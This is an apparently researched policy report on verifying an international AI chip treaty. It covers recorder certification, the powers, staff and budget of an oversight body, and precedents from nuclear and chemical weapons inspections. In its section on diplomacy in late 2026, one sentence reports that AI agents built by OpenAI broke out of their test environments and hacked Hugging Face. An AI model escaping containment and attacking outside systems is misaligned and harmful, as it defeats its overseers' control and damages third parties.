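The IAEA either develops its inspection equipment or tests products already on the market, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Equipment then goes through testing and review before the agency authorises its use. Published descriptions give more detail on these steps than on how long they take, so they are little help with a forecast. MacArthur and colleagues describe most IAEA inspections as "inspector-driven", because the agency designs and authenticates the instrument first and the host examines it afterwards. That order suits off-the-shelf cameras and seals better than a device with access to a state's most valuable models.

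#### Nuclear-test monitoring stations

The CTBTO, the organisation set up to monitor the ban on nuclear tests, certifies each monitoring station on site. CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System* describes four steps: a site survey, installation, certification and operation. Each station signs its data digitally and has tamper detectors on its equipment enclosures. Certification confirms that the equipment meets the specifications and that data reach Vienna on time.

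The secretariat started work in March 1997, according to its first head in a CTBTO (2013) anniversary book. The UN's *Procedures for IMS station certification* (1999) dates from May 1999, and the first stations were certified in 2000. Once the system was running, a single station could take less than a year. Builders worked on one in Madagascar from November 2000 to August 2001, and it had its certification visit in September, according to CTBTO's *Six more IMS stations certified*.

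The CTBTO certified 36 facilities in 2003, bringing the total to 83 (*International Monitoring System station certifications in 2003*). The total passed 200 in March 2007 (CTBTO, *Number of certified IMS facilities passes 200 mark*, 2007) and reached 300 in December 2019. The average pace fell from about 36 a year between 2003 and March 2007 to fewer than eight a year between then and December 2019. Today around 90 percent of the planned 337 facilities are running, which is still about 300.

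The last sites were the hardest, both logistically and politically, according to *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities*. The University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* describes how technicians had to travel to Antarctica for the final American infrasound station. Data centres are easier to reach, but their operators replace equipment constantly. At 36 sites a year, covering the 200 data centres in the earlier sampling example would take more than five years. The oversight body would need many more teams than the CTBTO had, or would have to start with the largest sites.

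*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one kind of add-on guarantee processor in less than two years. Given the record of these programmes, approval by a rival state could easily add another year or two, and writing the standard would take additional time.

### Whether certification must come before enforcement

The case for certifying recorders before punishing anyone has four premises:

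1. A penalty under a treaty needs a finding that other states accept.
2. If the finding rests on a recorder's log, the accused state can reply that the recorder was faulty or that inspectors planted the data.
3. Only tests that both sides accepted beforehand can answer that reply.
4. Tests after the accusation come too late, because the accused state has had the recorder in its own building and could have altered it.

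If all four premises are true, the oversight body can't enforce a rule with recorder data until it has certified the recorders. The dispute over CargoScan at Votkinsk makes the second premise believable. American agencies already apply a strict version of the principle, since they must treat data protected by unvalidated cryptography as unencrypted.

The third premise is the weakest. A whistleblower's documents, a power meter and a recorder that all pointed to the same forbidden run would be hard to dismiss, even if nobody had certified the recorder. The fourth premise also has an exception, because inspectors who had kept a sealed recorder from the same lot could test it later. The test would answer a claim that the design was faulty, but not a claim that someone had tampered with the unit in use.

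#### Provisional approval

FIPS 140 is a precedent for acting before certification is complete. In June 2024, the programme began giving two-year interim validations to modules that laboratories had submitted before that year. Government reviewers checked the laboratories' reports only for completeness, but accredited laboratories had already tested the modules in full. Recorders that nobody had attacked in a laboratory would have a much weaker claim to provisional approval.

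*Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2020) notes that weak measures are easier to negotiate, and that they can stand in for rigorous ones and reassure the public until states agree on the rigorous ones. The danger is that governments will settle for the weak measures and stop funding the rigorous ones. An expiry date would help, as would a rule that a provisional recorder's log could trigger an inspection but could not by itself justify a penalty.

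#### Human inspection

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical access can often substitute for technical methods that aren't ready. This is right for rules about the chips themselves. Inspectors can find an unregistered rack, notice that 1,000 chips are missing or report that guards turned them away, all without a recorder.

However, inspectors can't see what a running chip computes. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could verify many AI agreements today, but not rules on data-centre computations. They think states could verify those rules after five years of serious effort, and perhaps sooner. One scheme they describe needs purpose-built verification hardware and a data centre that all sides have checked.

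Enforcement could therefore begin with chip counts and access while recorders were still being certified. Penalties for a forbidden training run would usually have to wait until the recorders were certified, unless other evidence was strong enough.

### Who could certify

Accredited laboratories have the most capacity and experience, but under the Common Criteria, the maker chooses and pays the laboratory. Patel cites economists who blame this arrangement for poor evaluations. The oversight body could avoid the problem by assigning laboratories at random and paying them from a common fund. A government could still put pressure on a laboratory in its own territory.

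Some Chinese companies already accept foreign examiners. Alibaba Cloud and Hikvision both have modules on NIST's November list, presumably because validation helps them sell abroad. China's military would have no such reason to send its recorders to an American or Canadian programme.

The oversight body could also certify recorders itself, as the CTBTO certifies monitoring stations that local institutions then run under contract. This works well for checking installations, since one organisation can apply the same rules everywhere. Design review is harder, because the body would have to compete with chipmakers to hire chip-security specialists.

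Paired national teams would convince rivals the most, since each side would see the evidence for itself. They suit a treaty between two powers, but if ten states each insisted on a separate arrangement with every other, they would need 45 pairs. A larger treaty might use paired teams only to review the design and examine the dismantled samples, where a hidden flaw would do the most damage. Laboratories could then run the routine tests, and the oversight body could carry out the site visits.

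## What the oversight body would have to do

The oversight body would certify recorders, receive declarations, enter fabs and stores, keep the chip register, resolve anomalies and report its findings. Each of these six jobs needs a legal power that states would have to grant by treaty.

### Six jobs and the powers behind them

| Job | Power it needs | Result if states withhold the power |
|---|---|---|
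| Receive declarations | A duty on each state to report its fabs, stores and chips | Inspectors have no official figures to test |
| Enter fabs and stores | A right of entry at short notice, with visas and equipment | The host has time to hide things |
| Keep the chip register | A duty on owners to report every transfer, repair and loss | Entries go out of date within months |
| Certify recorders | Authority to set the standard, reject designs and withdraw certificates | Each host picks a recorder it likes |
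| Resolve anomalies | A right to question staff, copy records and inspect undeclared sites | Discrepancies stay unexplained |
| Report findings | A right to report without the accused state's consent | The accused state can suppress the report |

A treaty binds states, but companies own most of the fabs and chips, so each member would need domestic laws that make its companies report and admit inspectors. Scher and colleagues note that the United States passed such a law in 1998 for the Chemical Weapons Convention. AI rules in the EU, the United States and China already require developers to report on their own systems, but the United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) cautions that self-reporting does not replace outside verification.

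The right to enter fabs matters most in Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips. Taiwan's government might be unable to join a treaty as a state. Taiwan is outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips. The nuclear precedent doesn't settle whether Chinese inspectors could join the teams in Taiwan's fabs. China would probably want this, and Taiwan would probably resist it.

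Keeping the register could require a lot of paperwork. Under the MIRI draft, states would update their registers at least every 90 days, and would have to give 14 days' notice and get the technical body's approval before moving AI chips. If each of Nvidia's 65,000 to 70,000 racks a year moved once, in its own shipment, those moves alone would generate about 180 requests a day. Owners would combine shipments, but software would still have to approve routine requests.

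Resolving anomalies takes judgement. Suppose the register lists 12,000 chips at a site and inspectors count 11,940. The operator might say that 50 are at a repair shop and that a clerk entered ten twice. Inspectors would check the shop's records and perhaps visit it. If the 50 chips weren't there, they would question staff and ask to search other buildings. At each step the state gets a chance to correct an honest mistake, but it also gains time, so the treaty would need a deadline for every answer.

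### Reporting and punishing

Suppose inspectors find that 1,000 chips are missing and the state refuses to explain. An oversight body that only reports would have to pass its finding to another body to act on. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) notes that the IAEA only refers violations to the UN Security Council, which may then act. The United States and China each have a veto there, so a finding against either would bring no penalty from the council.

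If the oversight body also imposed penalties, an accused state would have much more reason to fight its findings. Members would be deciding whether 1,000 chips were missing while worrying about sanctions on an ally. States that feared penalties would also bargain to give inspectors less access before they signed.

Some domestic inspectors do hold both powers. American meat plants, for example, can't slaughter animals unless government inspectors are on site. But a government can enforce its rules through its own courts and police, whereas a state that rejects an international body's finding can expel its inspectors.

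The MIRI draft mostly separates verification from enforcement. Its technical body verifies compliance, and member states apply diplomatic pressure, then economic sanctions, then other means of disrupting a dangerous project. There are two exceptions. If the technical body can't tell what some chips are doing, their owner must switch them off. The draft also allows for chips that the treaty's executive council could disable remotely. Both measures could take effect without proof of a violation, which makes them fast but increases the risk of a mistaken shutdown.

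Trager and colleagues would make penalties automatic. Member states' own laws would restrict trade with any state that lacked certification. Governments normally have to act together to punish a violator, but these penalties would take effect unless governments acted together to block them.

A sensible compromise would let inspectors report their findings without a vote, attach a mild automatic consequence such as a halt to chip deliveries, and leave heavier sanctions to governments. This halt would hurt most countries but do little to one with its own fabs.

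### Five designs

The main proposals differ on who should run the oversight body and whom it should inspect. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes building an agency in phases. The table compares this plan with the MIRI draft, the certification scheme of Trager and colleagues, and two simpler arrangements.

| Design | Members and decisions | Access | Penalties |
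|---|---|---|---|
| Technical body of Scher and colleagues | Open to all states; the United States and China decide by consensus | Continuous at declared sites; elsewhere if the council approves | Member states apply sanctions |
| International AI Organization of Trager and colleagues | States, with a board that includes technical and civil-society members | The organisation checks states; national regulators check companies | Members restrict trade with uncertified states |
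| Phased agency of Belfield | Probably American allies, without China | Remote monitoring, then trial inspections | Exporters withhold advanced chips |
| Non-profit chip register | Companies that join by contract | Whatever the contracts allow | Chipmakers refuse to supply |
| US–Chinese arrangement | Two states, with no vote | Each inspects the other | Retaliation or withdrawal |

#### The MIRI draft

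The executive council would at first have only two members, the United States and China, so it could decide quickly when they agreed. It would appoint a director-general to a four-year term. In an emergency, the director-general could tighten the limits on training for up to 30 days without the council's approval. The council members would pay for the regular budget. Other states would have no vote, though the council could invite some of them to its debates.

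The council approves challenge inspections, which are on-demand searches of suspicious sites, by consensus. This is the weak point, because it appears to give China and the United States a veto over searches on their own territory. The veto would matter most at hidden data centres, since inspectors would already have continuous access to declared ones.

Scher and colleagues rely on each power's own intelligence gathering to fill this gap. They also propose that a training run above 10^22 operations start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site have both approved it in writing. This protects both powers by giving each a direct check on the other's work, but either could also use it to delay the other's harmless research.

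#### Certifying whole jurisdictions

The International AI Organization would check whether a country's regulator enforced the agreed standards, much as existing bodies do for civil aviation and shipping. Foreign inspectors would mostly stay out of companies, which would protect commercial secrets. States without a capable regulator could ask the organization to monitor their companies.

This works well if the government is honest and the worry is a careless or dishonest company, but badly for a treaty between rivals, because a government that hides chips can also tell its regulator not to look for them. Trager and colleagues limit their scheme to civilian AI and expect military agreements to be slower and harder. They also recommend exploring a register of chip owners with unique hardware identifiers, which would be useful under any of the five designs.

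#### A phased agency

Belfield's agency would grow out of the existing government institutes that test AI models. The institutes would first agree on common tests, then on common safety standards. The agency would later check that companies met the standards, and eventually try out inspections of the largest data centres. Like the IAEA, it would also help its members benefit from the technology.

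As a penalty, members of a separate Secure Chips Agreement would not export large quantities of advanced chips to states that failed the agency's checks. Only a few exporters would need to join: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

However, Belfield expects China to stay outside the agreement, in which case the agency couldn't verify Chinese fabs or data centres. Export controls already deny China many advanced chips, so threatening to withhold them would put little pressure on it. An offer to relax the controls in return for inspections might work better. The agreement could also annoy big chip importers, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, that had no say in its rules.

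#### A non-profit register

A non-profit organisation could start a register without a treaty. Chipmakers would report their sales to it and sell only to buyers who register. Buyers would then have a reason to keep their entries up to date, because they would want the next generation of chips.

The organisation would have no right to enter buildings and no power over governments, and a chipmaker could stop reporting when its contract ended. But a few years of sales records would give a later treaty body much of its initial inventory.

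#### A US–Chinese arrangement

Two states can verify a treaty themselves without creating an organisation, as the parties to the INF and START treaties did. A bilateral AI treaty could work the same way, and neither country would have to trust officials from a third country.

*Local detours on a narrow path*, a forum post about how AI treaties might fail, notes that IAEA inspectors already do verification work for nuclear power in China alongside two Chinese agencies, and suggests this as a precedent for AI. Secrecy would be a bigger obstacle for AI than for nuclear power. A proposal in Lawfare, an American legal publication, would use cryptography to let one country run an agreed check on its private data and prove the result to the other. Harack and colleagues expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile AI devices in weapons, so a first agreement would do better to cover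 only data centres.

A bilateral treaty would leave out much of the supply chain. The two countries would need separate agreements to count chips in Taiwan and memory in South Korea.

### Staff and budget

In Shavit's 2023 example, inspectors check 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checks 1,000 a year, or four or five per working day, the oversight body would need about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

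The world has far more AI chips now, so finding the same number of stolen chips takes more checks. Suppose the estimated 38 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 are 20 million physical chips, each about twice as fast as an H100. Suppose also that inspectors check a random sample every three months, large enough to have a 90 percent chance of including at least one missing chip.

| Missing chips | Checks a year | Inspectors | Time for the missing chips to reach 10^24 operations |
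|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 18,400 | 18 | 14 hours |
| 1,000 | 184,000 | 184 | 6 days |
| 100 | 1.84 million | 1,840 | 2 months |

Shavit's figure is therefore still about right for detecting a theft of 1,000 chips. Detecting a theft of 100 chips would take more than six times as many inspectors as the IAEA had. Remote location checks could reduce the number of inspectors needed.

Watching factories could take more people than checking chips. The INF Treaty allowed up to 30 monitors per plant, enough to staff six posts day and night at about five people per post. Scher and colleagues think that only two or three plants probably support the TSMC process used for most AI chips. Newer processes, memory, packaging and Chinese production might bring the total to 15 plants, which would need 450 monitors at 30 per plant.

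The other numbers are rougher guesses:

- The laboratories might need 100 people to review recorder designs, attack them and dismantle samples.
- Certifying 200 data centres in two years would take ten teams of four, if each team certified ten sites a year.
- If 0.5 percent of the 184,000 chip checks turned up a discrepancy and each took one person a week to resolve, anomalies would occupy about 20 people.
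- Another 80 might run the register and study declarations and satellite images.

These add up to about 870 people. Managers, lawyers, translators and security staff could bring the total to roughly 1,200. At $250,000 per person, including travel and equipment, the oversight body would cost about $300 million a year.

That is two-thirds of the $450 million requested for the American export-control bureau in 2027, and comes to $15 a year for each registered chip. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, it would buy 9,600 chips, with about as much computing power as Nvidia shipped every seven hours at the end of that year. Looking for thefts of 100 chips would add at least $400 million, which is still small compared with what the industry spends. The main obstacle is therefore unlikely to be money, but it might be hiring 100 chip-security specialists.

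Cameras could replace many of the monitors. The IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras, 400 other sensors and 23,000 seals to help a few hundred inspectors cover over 700 facilities, according to figures Scher and colleagues quote. A chip body would probably start with more people and fewer instruments, because it would first have to develop or adapt the instruments.

### Where diplomacy stood in late 2026

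According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the UN General Assembly's 2026 debate, while five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier. Recent incidents had made the subject more urgent. In July, for example, AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

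The strongest call for an oversight body came on 22 September, in a joint statement by leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission. They asked for compulsory testing of advanced models before release, and asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI crossed agreed thresholds. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore among the signatories. *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (Hallas, 2026) notes that the call echoes a proposal for a global body by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

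The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Of the three countries that dominate chipmaking equipment, only the Netherlands did. In addition, the requirements Stanciuc describes concern AI models and do not include counting chips. The signatories could create a testing body by themselves, but they could not verify chip production without several of the countries that did not sign.

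The next day, the UN Security Council discussed the safety risks of advanced AI at a meeting called by France. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed evaluation and verification systems for states, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the council that labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

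The American government disagreed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned the council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts President Trump's earlier call for leaving AI "exactly where it is" with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but also that AI had bad elements that needed careful management (*'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'*, Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

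China is more open to oversight, on its own terms. It does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). On 24 November, its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called for the UN to be the main channel for governing technology and objected to "technological barriers" (Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026)). China would therefore probably reject an agency that was run by American allies and restricted chip exports as a penalty. Its support for the UN also does not mean it would accept inspectors in its fabs.

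The UN has mostly created forums for discussion. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) describes the Geneva meeting of 6–7 July as the first dedicated to AI governance and open to all UN members. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that in November Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to work towards a framework with "credible and independent oversight".

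The two powers have also negotiated directly. Beijing announced an AI safety dialogue as a result of the Trump–Xi summit in May, but Washington did not at first issue a matching statement, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. By October they had a narrow deal on AI incidents. Such a deal could get officials used to exchanging sensitive information, but it falls far short of granting a right to inspect anything.

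Researchers have gone further than their governments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to turn general goals into claims that the other side can check, using oversight, proofs or infrastructure, and how the two countries could develop verification tools that both trust. It calls for more research and testing before anyone settles on practical arrangements.

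Domestically, the US government has preferred agreements with companies. In early December the White House said that American developers would set minimum oversight standards by 31 January 2027 and hire an outside auditor, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. An auditor hired by the companies could not reassure China, for the same reason TSMC's own auditors could not.

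### Whether AI is too unlike nuclear material

Most of these proposals borrow from nuclear inspections, and sceptics doubt that the comparison holds. Belfield answers three of their criticisms.

The first objection is that states agreed on the nuclear danger when they founded the IAEA, but don't yet agree on the danger from AI. Belfield replies that the leading states already see AI as a possible threat to national security, and that tests of new models will show how serious it is. The events of 2026 only partly support this reply, since governments take the risk more seriously than before but the United States still rejects global controls.

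The second criticism is that AI is software, while uranium is a physical material that inspectors can weigh. Belfield replies that although a finished model is software, training a large one takes enormous amounts of equipment and electricity. The equipment also comes from fewer suppliers. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas Belfield counts six to 59 manufacturers for each type of sensitive nuclear equipment.

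This reply works as long as dangerous models need many chips. The computation needed to reach a given ability has been falling by a factor of three each year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and their draft allows runs below 10^22 without approval. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb has not fallen in the same way. To address the falling need for computation, they would also restrict research into better algorithms, which would give inspectors the much harder job of monitoring what scientists work on.

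The third criticism is that the IAEA has failed. Belfield replies that most assessments find it remarkably successful, and that 178 of the UN's 193 members belong to it. But India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the NPT, and North Korea did so after leaving it. Four exceptions in half a century might be acceptable for an AI treaty meant to limit an arms race. But Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligent AI could kill everyone, so for them even one exception would be too many.

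The body would also have little time to catch a violation. In the staffing example, 1,000 missing chips could finish a forbidden training run in six days, probably before inspectors noticed they were gone. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the worry that a country with AI chips could break out of the treaty before others could respond. Destroying the chips and factories would give much more warning, because rebuilding them might take a decade or more, but everyone would lose the benefits of existing AI, so they chose to keep the chips under constant watch instead.

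Baker concludes from the nuclear record that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of checking AI would be no worse than those arms control has already managed. This preparation means developing secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and setting up an incomplete verification system early, with legal powers to close its gaps quickly once governments want it to. A body with 20 inspectors and half a register could grow within a few years, but one without a right of entry would have to wait for a new treaty to get one.

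## How long earlier verification bodies took to start work

Arms control verification has often started small and grown later. The table compares ten agreements, from the founding of the IAEA in 1956 to the Iran nuclear deal of 2015.

| Agreement | Talks began | Signed or agreed | In force | First inspection | Signature to first inspection | First formal finding of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
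| IAEA Statute | 1954 | Oct 1956 | July 1957 | 1962 | Over 5 years | July 1991 (Iraq) |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | About 1972 | About 4 years | July 1991 (Iraq) |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1969 | April 1972 | March 1975 | Never | None | None by an inspecting body |
| INF Treaty | Nov 1981 | Dec 1987 | June 1988 | July 1988 | 7 months | July 2014 (Russia) |
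| Iraq ceasefire terms | Imposed | April 1991 | April 1991 | May 1991 | 6 weeks | July 1991 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | Jan 1993 | April 1997 | June 1997 | 4 years 5 months | July 2020 (Syria) |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Jan 1994 | Sept 1996 | Not in force | None | None | None |
| IAEA Additional Protocol | 1996 | Sept 1997 | Dec 1997 | About 1998 | About 1 year | None under the protocol alone |
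| New START | 2009 | April 2010 | Feb 2011 | April 2011 | 1 year | Jan 2023 (Russia) |
| Iran nuclear deal | Feb 2014 | July 2015 | Jan 2016 | By Jan 2016 | Up to 6 months | July 2019 |

The Additional Protocol gives the IAEA more power to look for undeclared nuclear work. Each country adopts it separately, so the table uses the dates for Australia, the first to do so. The date of the first inspection under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is also approximate. It is based on the assumption that inspectors started work in Finland soon after the first safeguards agreement under the treaty took effect there in February 1972.

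The last column mixes different kinds of finding. The IAEA's board of governors ruled against Iraq, and the executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) ruled against Syria. The INF Treaty and New START had no organisation that could rule on a breach, so their entries show when the United States formally accused Russia. The entry for Iran shows when the IAEA reported that Iran had more enriched uranium than the deal allowed, over a year after the United States left it.

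Most of these findings came decades after the first inspection, but that delay is a poor measure of how fast inspectors can work, because for most of that time either nobody broke the rules or nobody noticed violations. In Iraq, where inspectors arrived expecting violations, the first finding took three and a half months. In June 1991, Iraqi guards fired warning shots as inspectors photographed lorries removing uranium-enrichment equipment from a site, and the IAEA's board ruled against Iraq three weeks later.

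### Quick starts and slow ones

Inspectors reached Iraq so quickly because it had just lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council had made inspections a condition of the ceasefire, so no parliament had to ratify anything. The council created the UN Special Commission to deal with Iraq's missiles and chemical and biological weapons, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. The council could not impose inspections of American or Chinese chips in this way, because either country could veto them.

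The INF Treaty and New START needed only two ratifications, and inspections began within about a year of signature. Having only two parties did less to shorten the negotiations. The INF negotiations took six years and broke down for more than a year in the middle. START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, took nine years of intermittent negotiation, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a model AI treaty similar to the MIRI draft. New START took only about a year to negotiate, partly because the two sides could reuse START's definitions and inspection methods.

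The bilateral treaties also required few inspections. Baker puts their annual quotas at between 10 and 28. By comparison, OPCW inspectors completed 125 inspections in 22 countries in their first seven months.

Verification of the Iran deal could start quickly because the IAEA had been inspecting Iranian nuclear plants for decades. It needed more access and more people in Iran, but it already had laboratories, cameras and trained inspectors. The NPT also relied on an existing body, since the IAEA was more than ten years old when the treaty entered into force. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* points out that AI has no such body, so its treaty would have to create one.

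Once states had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, ratification caused most of the delay. They had already negotiated for 12 years, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use*. The convention could enter into force only 180 days after the 65th ratification. Stock's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* reports that 154 states had signed by December 1993, but only Fiji, Mauritius, the Seychelles and Sweden had ratified by the end of that year. The 65th ratification came on 31 October 1996, and waiting for it took up 45 of the 51 months between signature and entry into force. The convention's terms would have allowed it to enter into force in January 1995, more than two years earlier than it did.

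The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty can't enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, so any one of them can block it, and several have done so for three decades. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed ratification by any 65 states, so no single state could hold it up. A chip treaty could copy that rule, but the treaty would be of little use without the few countries that make the chips and the memory, so in practice each of them would have a veto.

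### What the OPCW did before day one

A preparatory commission is a temporary organisation that signatories set up to prepare for a treaty before it takes effect. The commission for the OPCW dates from 13 January 1993, when the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature, and it first met in The Hague on 8 February. It had 162 member states and took every decision by consensus. Its *Final Report of the Preparatory Commission* (1997) records 16 sessions over four years and a core budget of 115.5 million guilders, plus another 30.4 million for the last six months, which was very roughly $80 million in total.

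Nobody knew when the 65th country would ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the preparatory commission planned its work in two phases. In the first, a secretariat of up to 123 people drafted procedures, chose equipment and designed a computer system for confidential declarations. The 65th ratification started the second phase, which raised the staff limit to 229. Hiring fell behind, and by 11 April 1997, less than three weeks before the convention entered into force, the secretariat had filled only 175 posts.

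These staff did not include inspectors. In January 1997, 148 trainees began a five-month course at 24 locations in 14 countries. The OPCW's *Background Paper on the Conduct of Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003) reports that 111 qualified inspectors were available when operations began. They included 42 specialists in chemical production, 29 in chemical munitions and 17 analytical chemists. A second group trained in early 1998, and the OPCW had 205 inspectors by the end of that year. Training was fairly quick, but many of the recruits were already experts in their fields.

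The commission opened a laboratory and equipment store near The Hague in September 1996. It bought about 15,000 items of equipment and checked them against specifications its members had approved. Several states also tested the major items. Finland gave the commission a database for identifying chemicals, and the United States gave it computers for planning inspections.

The commission did less well at drafting rules, finishing ten of the 23 agreements and guidelines assigned to it by the resolution that created it. Feakes and Kenyon (2000), in *The CWC Paris Resolution*, count about 60 unresolved issues when the convention entered into force, including new ones the commission had found during its work. They argue that the OPCW could still do its job, and that practical experience easily settled some questions diplomats had debated for years. Kenyon had run the commission's secretariat, so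 he had reason to judge it kindly, but inspectors did start work about a month after entry into force.

Money was also short. Two weeks before entry into force, 97 member states still owed a total of 11.3 million guilders for the second phase, more than a third of its budget.

#### Two other preparatory commissions

The IAEA's commission lasted a much shorter time. Seventy countries signed the agency's statute on 26 October 1956, according to Hansard (1957), the record of the British parliament. According to the IAEA, the commission started work in February 1957 and the first General Conference met in October. The *Statute* had entered into force in July. This was quick, but the commission didn't have to prepare a corps of inspectors. Roehrlich's *Inspectors for peace* describes the early IAEA as mainly a scientific and technical organisation that took on its far-reaching inspection role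 only with the NPT in 1970.

The preparatory commission for the test-ban treaty organization (CTBTO) began in November 1996 and still exists because the treaty has never entered into force. It has already built most of its monitoring network, since states can host sensors on their own territory without waiting for the treaty, as Baker notes. The network detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. But the CTBTO can't send inspectors to the site of a suspected test until the treaty is in force, and even then 30 of the 51 members of its executive council would have to approve the inspection.

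States could prepare for an AI treaty in the same way, but they would still need the treaty to get inspectors into an unwilling country.

### The OPCW's first months

The convention gave states 30 days after entry into force to declare their chemical weapons and relevant industry. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Organisation on the Implementation of the Convention* (1998), 31 of 87 states met the deadline. By the end of 1997, membership had grown to 105 states, and 73 of them had sent declarations, many of which were incomplete. The OPCW had to handle the declarations on paper because its electronic document system was late.

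*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would give states 120 days to find every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, list the chips and move them to declared sites. That looks very ambitious, because most governments missed the deadline for chemical plants even though companies only had to report the plants and did not have to move them.

States also declared far fewer plants than the OPCW had planned for:

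| Type of chemical plant site | Number planned for | Number declared by the end of 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 (more dangerous chemicals with some civilian uses) | 950 | 265 |
| Schedule 3 (chemicals that industry makes in large amounts) | 1,500 | 394 |
| Other organic chemicals | 15,000 | 3,589 |

Some states blamed missing declarations, and others thought governments had failed to identify all the companies that used the chemicals. The OPCW couldn't tell who was right. A chip body would start with better figures, because it could compare owners' declarations with chipmakers' sales.

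Matching sales with purchases could still be hard. About 91 percent of the declared international transfers of Schedule 2 chemicals could not be reconciled because the importing and exporting states declared different amounts, in some cases differing by a factor of ten or more. Chips should be easier to match, since each one has an identifier and counting them doesn't require measuring concentration. Even so, given how often the chemical declarations disagreed, the body running a new register shouldn't treat every mismatch as a sign of cheating.

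#### Instruments that stayed at home

Inspectors took no equipment for chemical analysis on any inspection in 1997. When they needed a sample tested, they used the inspected state's instruments and either did the analysis themselves or watched it being done.

The OPCW's main instrument for this work, a gas chromatograph–mass spectrometer, identifies a chemical by comparing its pattern with a library of known patterns. Companies feared that it would reveal trade secrets, so engineers developed a "blinded" mode that searches only for chemicals in the OPCW's own library. In 1997 they were still modifying the instrument, and the library had patterns for fewer than a tenth of the chemicals likely to matter. The blinded mode is also less certain because it searches a small library, and it can occasionally produce a false match.

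Inspectors began using OPCW analysis equipment routinely in 2000, at a plant in India that was destroying chemical weapons. They first used it at an industrial site in March 2001, almost four years after the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force. Cost and limited need explain part of the delay, so not all of it was development time. Still, the equipment was a modified commercial product with a much simpler job than a training recorder would have.

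Some of the trouble was political. The Acronym Institute, which covered the OPCW's first conference in May 1997, reported that a dispute over the list of approved equipment helped delay the organisation's first budget. Later, when the OPCW had to replace equipment that was no longer sold, it gave states 30 days to examine the new model. Some states didn't examine it and then refused to let it into the country. In one exercise, a chemical sample was held up at the host country's border for more than 15 months.

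#### Access to companies

Inspections of weapons sites moved much faster than inspections of industry. By mid-November 1997, inspectors had visited every declared weapons store and former weapons factory. They had only just started inspecting Schedule 2 plants, and visited four by the end of the year.

The United States did not pass the law requiring its companies to report until 1998, and according to Feakes and Kenyon, its industry declaration was missing for the OPCW's first three years. During that time, chemical companies in other countries were admitting inspectors. This imbalance led to arguments about how the OPCW chose sites, and Feakes and Kenyon doubt that all of these arguments would have arisen if the American declaration had been on time. A chip treaty would face the same problem if inspectors entered Taiwanese fabs before Congress had passed the law needed to let them into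 American data centres.

The OPCW's experience also suggests that a chip body would need more inspectors than the earlier staffing example assumed. Its health and safety branch recommended that each inspector spend no more than about 120 days a year on site. At four or five chips a day, each inspector could check about 540 chips a year instead of 1,000. Looking for thefts of 1,000 chips would then take about 340 inspectors rather than 184, unless owners sent the chips to the inspectors.

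### Strong systems that began as weak ones

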